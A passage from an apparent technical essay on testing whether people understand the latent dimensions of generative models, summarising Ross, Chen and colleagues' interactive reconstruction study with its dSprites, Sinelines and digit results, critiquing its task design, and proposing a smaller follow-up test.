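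With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, this method also accepted 26% to 30% of images from four unfamiliar datasets. A simpler method, based on distances to the codes of training images, accepted 34.5% to 100%. The test can mislead partly because an unfamiliar image can settle at the same point as a familiar one. The unfamiliar images were intact images of other subjects, so the error rates for broken decoder outputs could be quite different.

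### Do people learn anything from the row?

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people can understand the dimensions of a generative model. They began with two artificial datasets whose true factors they knew. In dSprites, the white 2D shapes vary in shape, rotation, size, and horizontal and vertical position. In Sinelines, each example is a curve of 64 points that adds a straight line to a wave:

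$$x_t=z_1t+z_2+z_3\sin(z_4t+z_5)$$

For each dataset, they compared three models, each with five latent dimensions. The ground-truth model took the real factors as its input, so its dimensions had clear meanings. The others were a plain autoencoder, whose dimensions mixed the factors heavily, and a VAE, which partly separated them.

In the interactive reconstruction task, participants saw an image, a target and a slider for each dimension. They had to move the sliders until the image matched the target to within 90%, and could skip a target after 30 seconds. In the single-dimension task, they saw one image and had to say whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. To help them, one version showed traversals, and the other showed groups of example images with low, medium and high values of that dimension.

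The two datasets and three task versions made six conditions, each with 15 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Every participant worked with all three models. The table gives the average share of targets completed or questions answered correctly. Guessing would give .33 in the single-dimension task.

| Task | Dataset | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive reconstruction | dSprites | .15 | .51 | .75 |
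| Interactive reconstruction | Sinelines | .34 | .63 | .83 |
| Single dimension, traversals | dSprites | .56 | .73 | .60 |
| Single dimension, examples | dSprites | .61 | .76 | .75 |
| Single dimension, examples | Sinelines | .81 | .67 | .65 |

Interactive reconstruction clearly separated the ground-truth models from the plain autoencoders on both datasets. The single-dimension task did not do so reliably. None of its differences passed the strict threshold that Ross and colleagues set to account for their 435 statistical tests, and the autoencoder scored highest on Sinelines.

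Each traversal in this study ran from a value between the 1st and 5th percentiles of its dimension to one between the 95th and 99th, but correct scaling alone did not make the task informative. The sliders in the more successful task used a less careful rule, the observed minimum and maximum.

The study did not compare scaled steps with fixed ones, so it doesn't show that scaling is unimportant. Its percentiles also didn't account for correlations between latent dimensions. Ross and colleagues took ordinary codes and replaced one number in each, which could produce unusual combinations of values in the autoencoder.

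The single-dimension task also had faults. Some factors are symmetric, so a barely rotated shape looks the same as one rotated almost a full turn, yet the task counted one as low and the other as high. On Sinelines, a change in the height of a slow wave could look like a change in the line's slope. People could also answer without understanding the dimension, by picking the example that looked most like the image in question. One participant described this as "blind trust" in "visual matching". The autoencoder's high and low examples on Sinelines were sometimes so uniform that matching was trivial.

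Layout also made a difference. With traversals of dSprites, participants struggled with horizontal position but answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly. The images ran from left to right, so a shape moving sideways was easy to confuse with the layout. Stacking the images vertically or playing them as an animation may work better for a dimension that moves things sideways.

Ross and colleagues then used interactive reconstruction on handwritten digits, with 15 new participants for each model. With five continuous dimensions, people completed 38% of the targets with a plain autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with a β-TCVAE. They completed 73% with a β-TCVAE that also had a separate control for the digit. These averages exclude anyone who completed no targets. For the ten-dimensional models, this left 88% of the people who used the version with the digit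 control but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder, so the reported gap between them, 71% against 35%, is probably too small.

Completing a target doesn't prove understanding either. In a separate study, ten students thought aloud as they worked, and those who couldn't make sense of the sliders often moved them one by one and watched the similarity percentage. Still, nine of the ten found the model with the digit control easiest to understand and label, and none found the autoencoder comprehensible. Most students also complained that the percentage didn't match how similar the images looked, so the choice of image measure affects this test too.

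We could use a smaller version of the test to check the explanation of a single dimension. We would give people the label and the row, then show them a new starting image and a target that differs from it only in that dimension. We would record the direction of their first move, because they make it before any feedback. If the explanation helps, they should choose the right direction much more than half the time, and more often than people who have not seen the explanation. We could test a sentence written by a system such as LatentExplainer in the same way.
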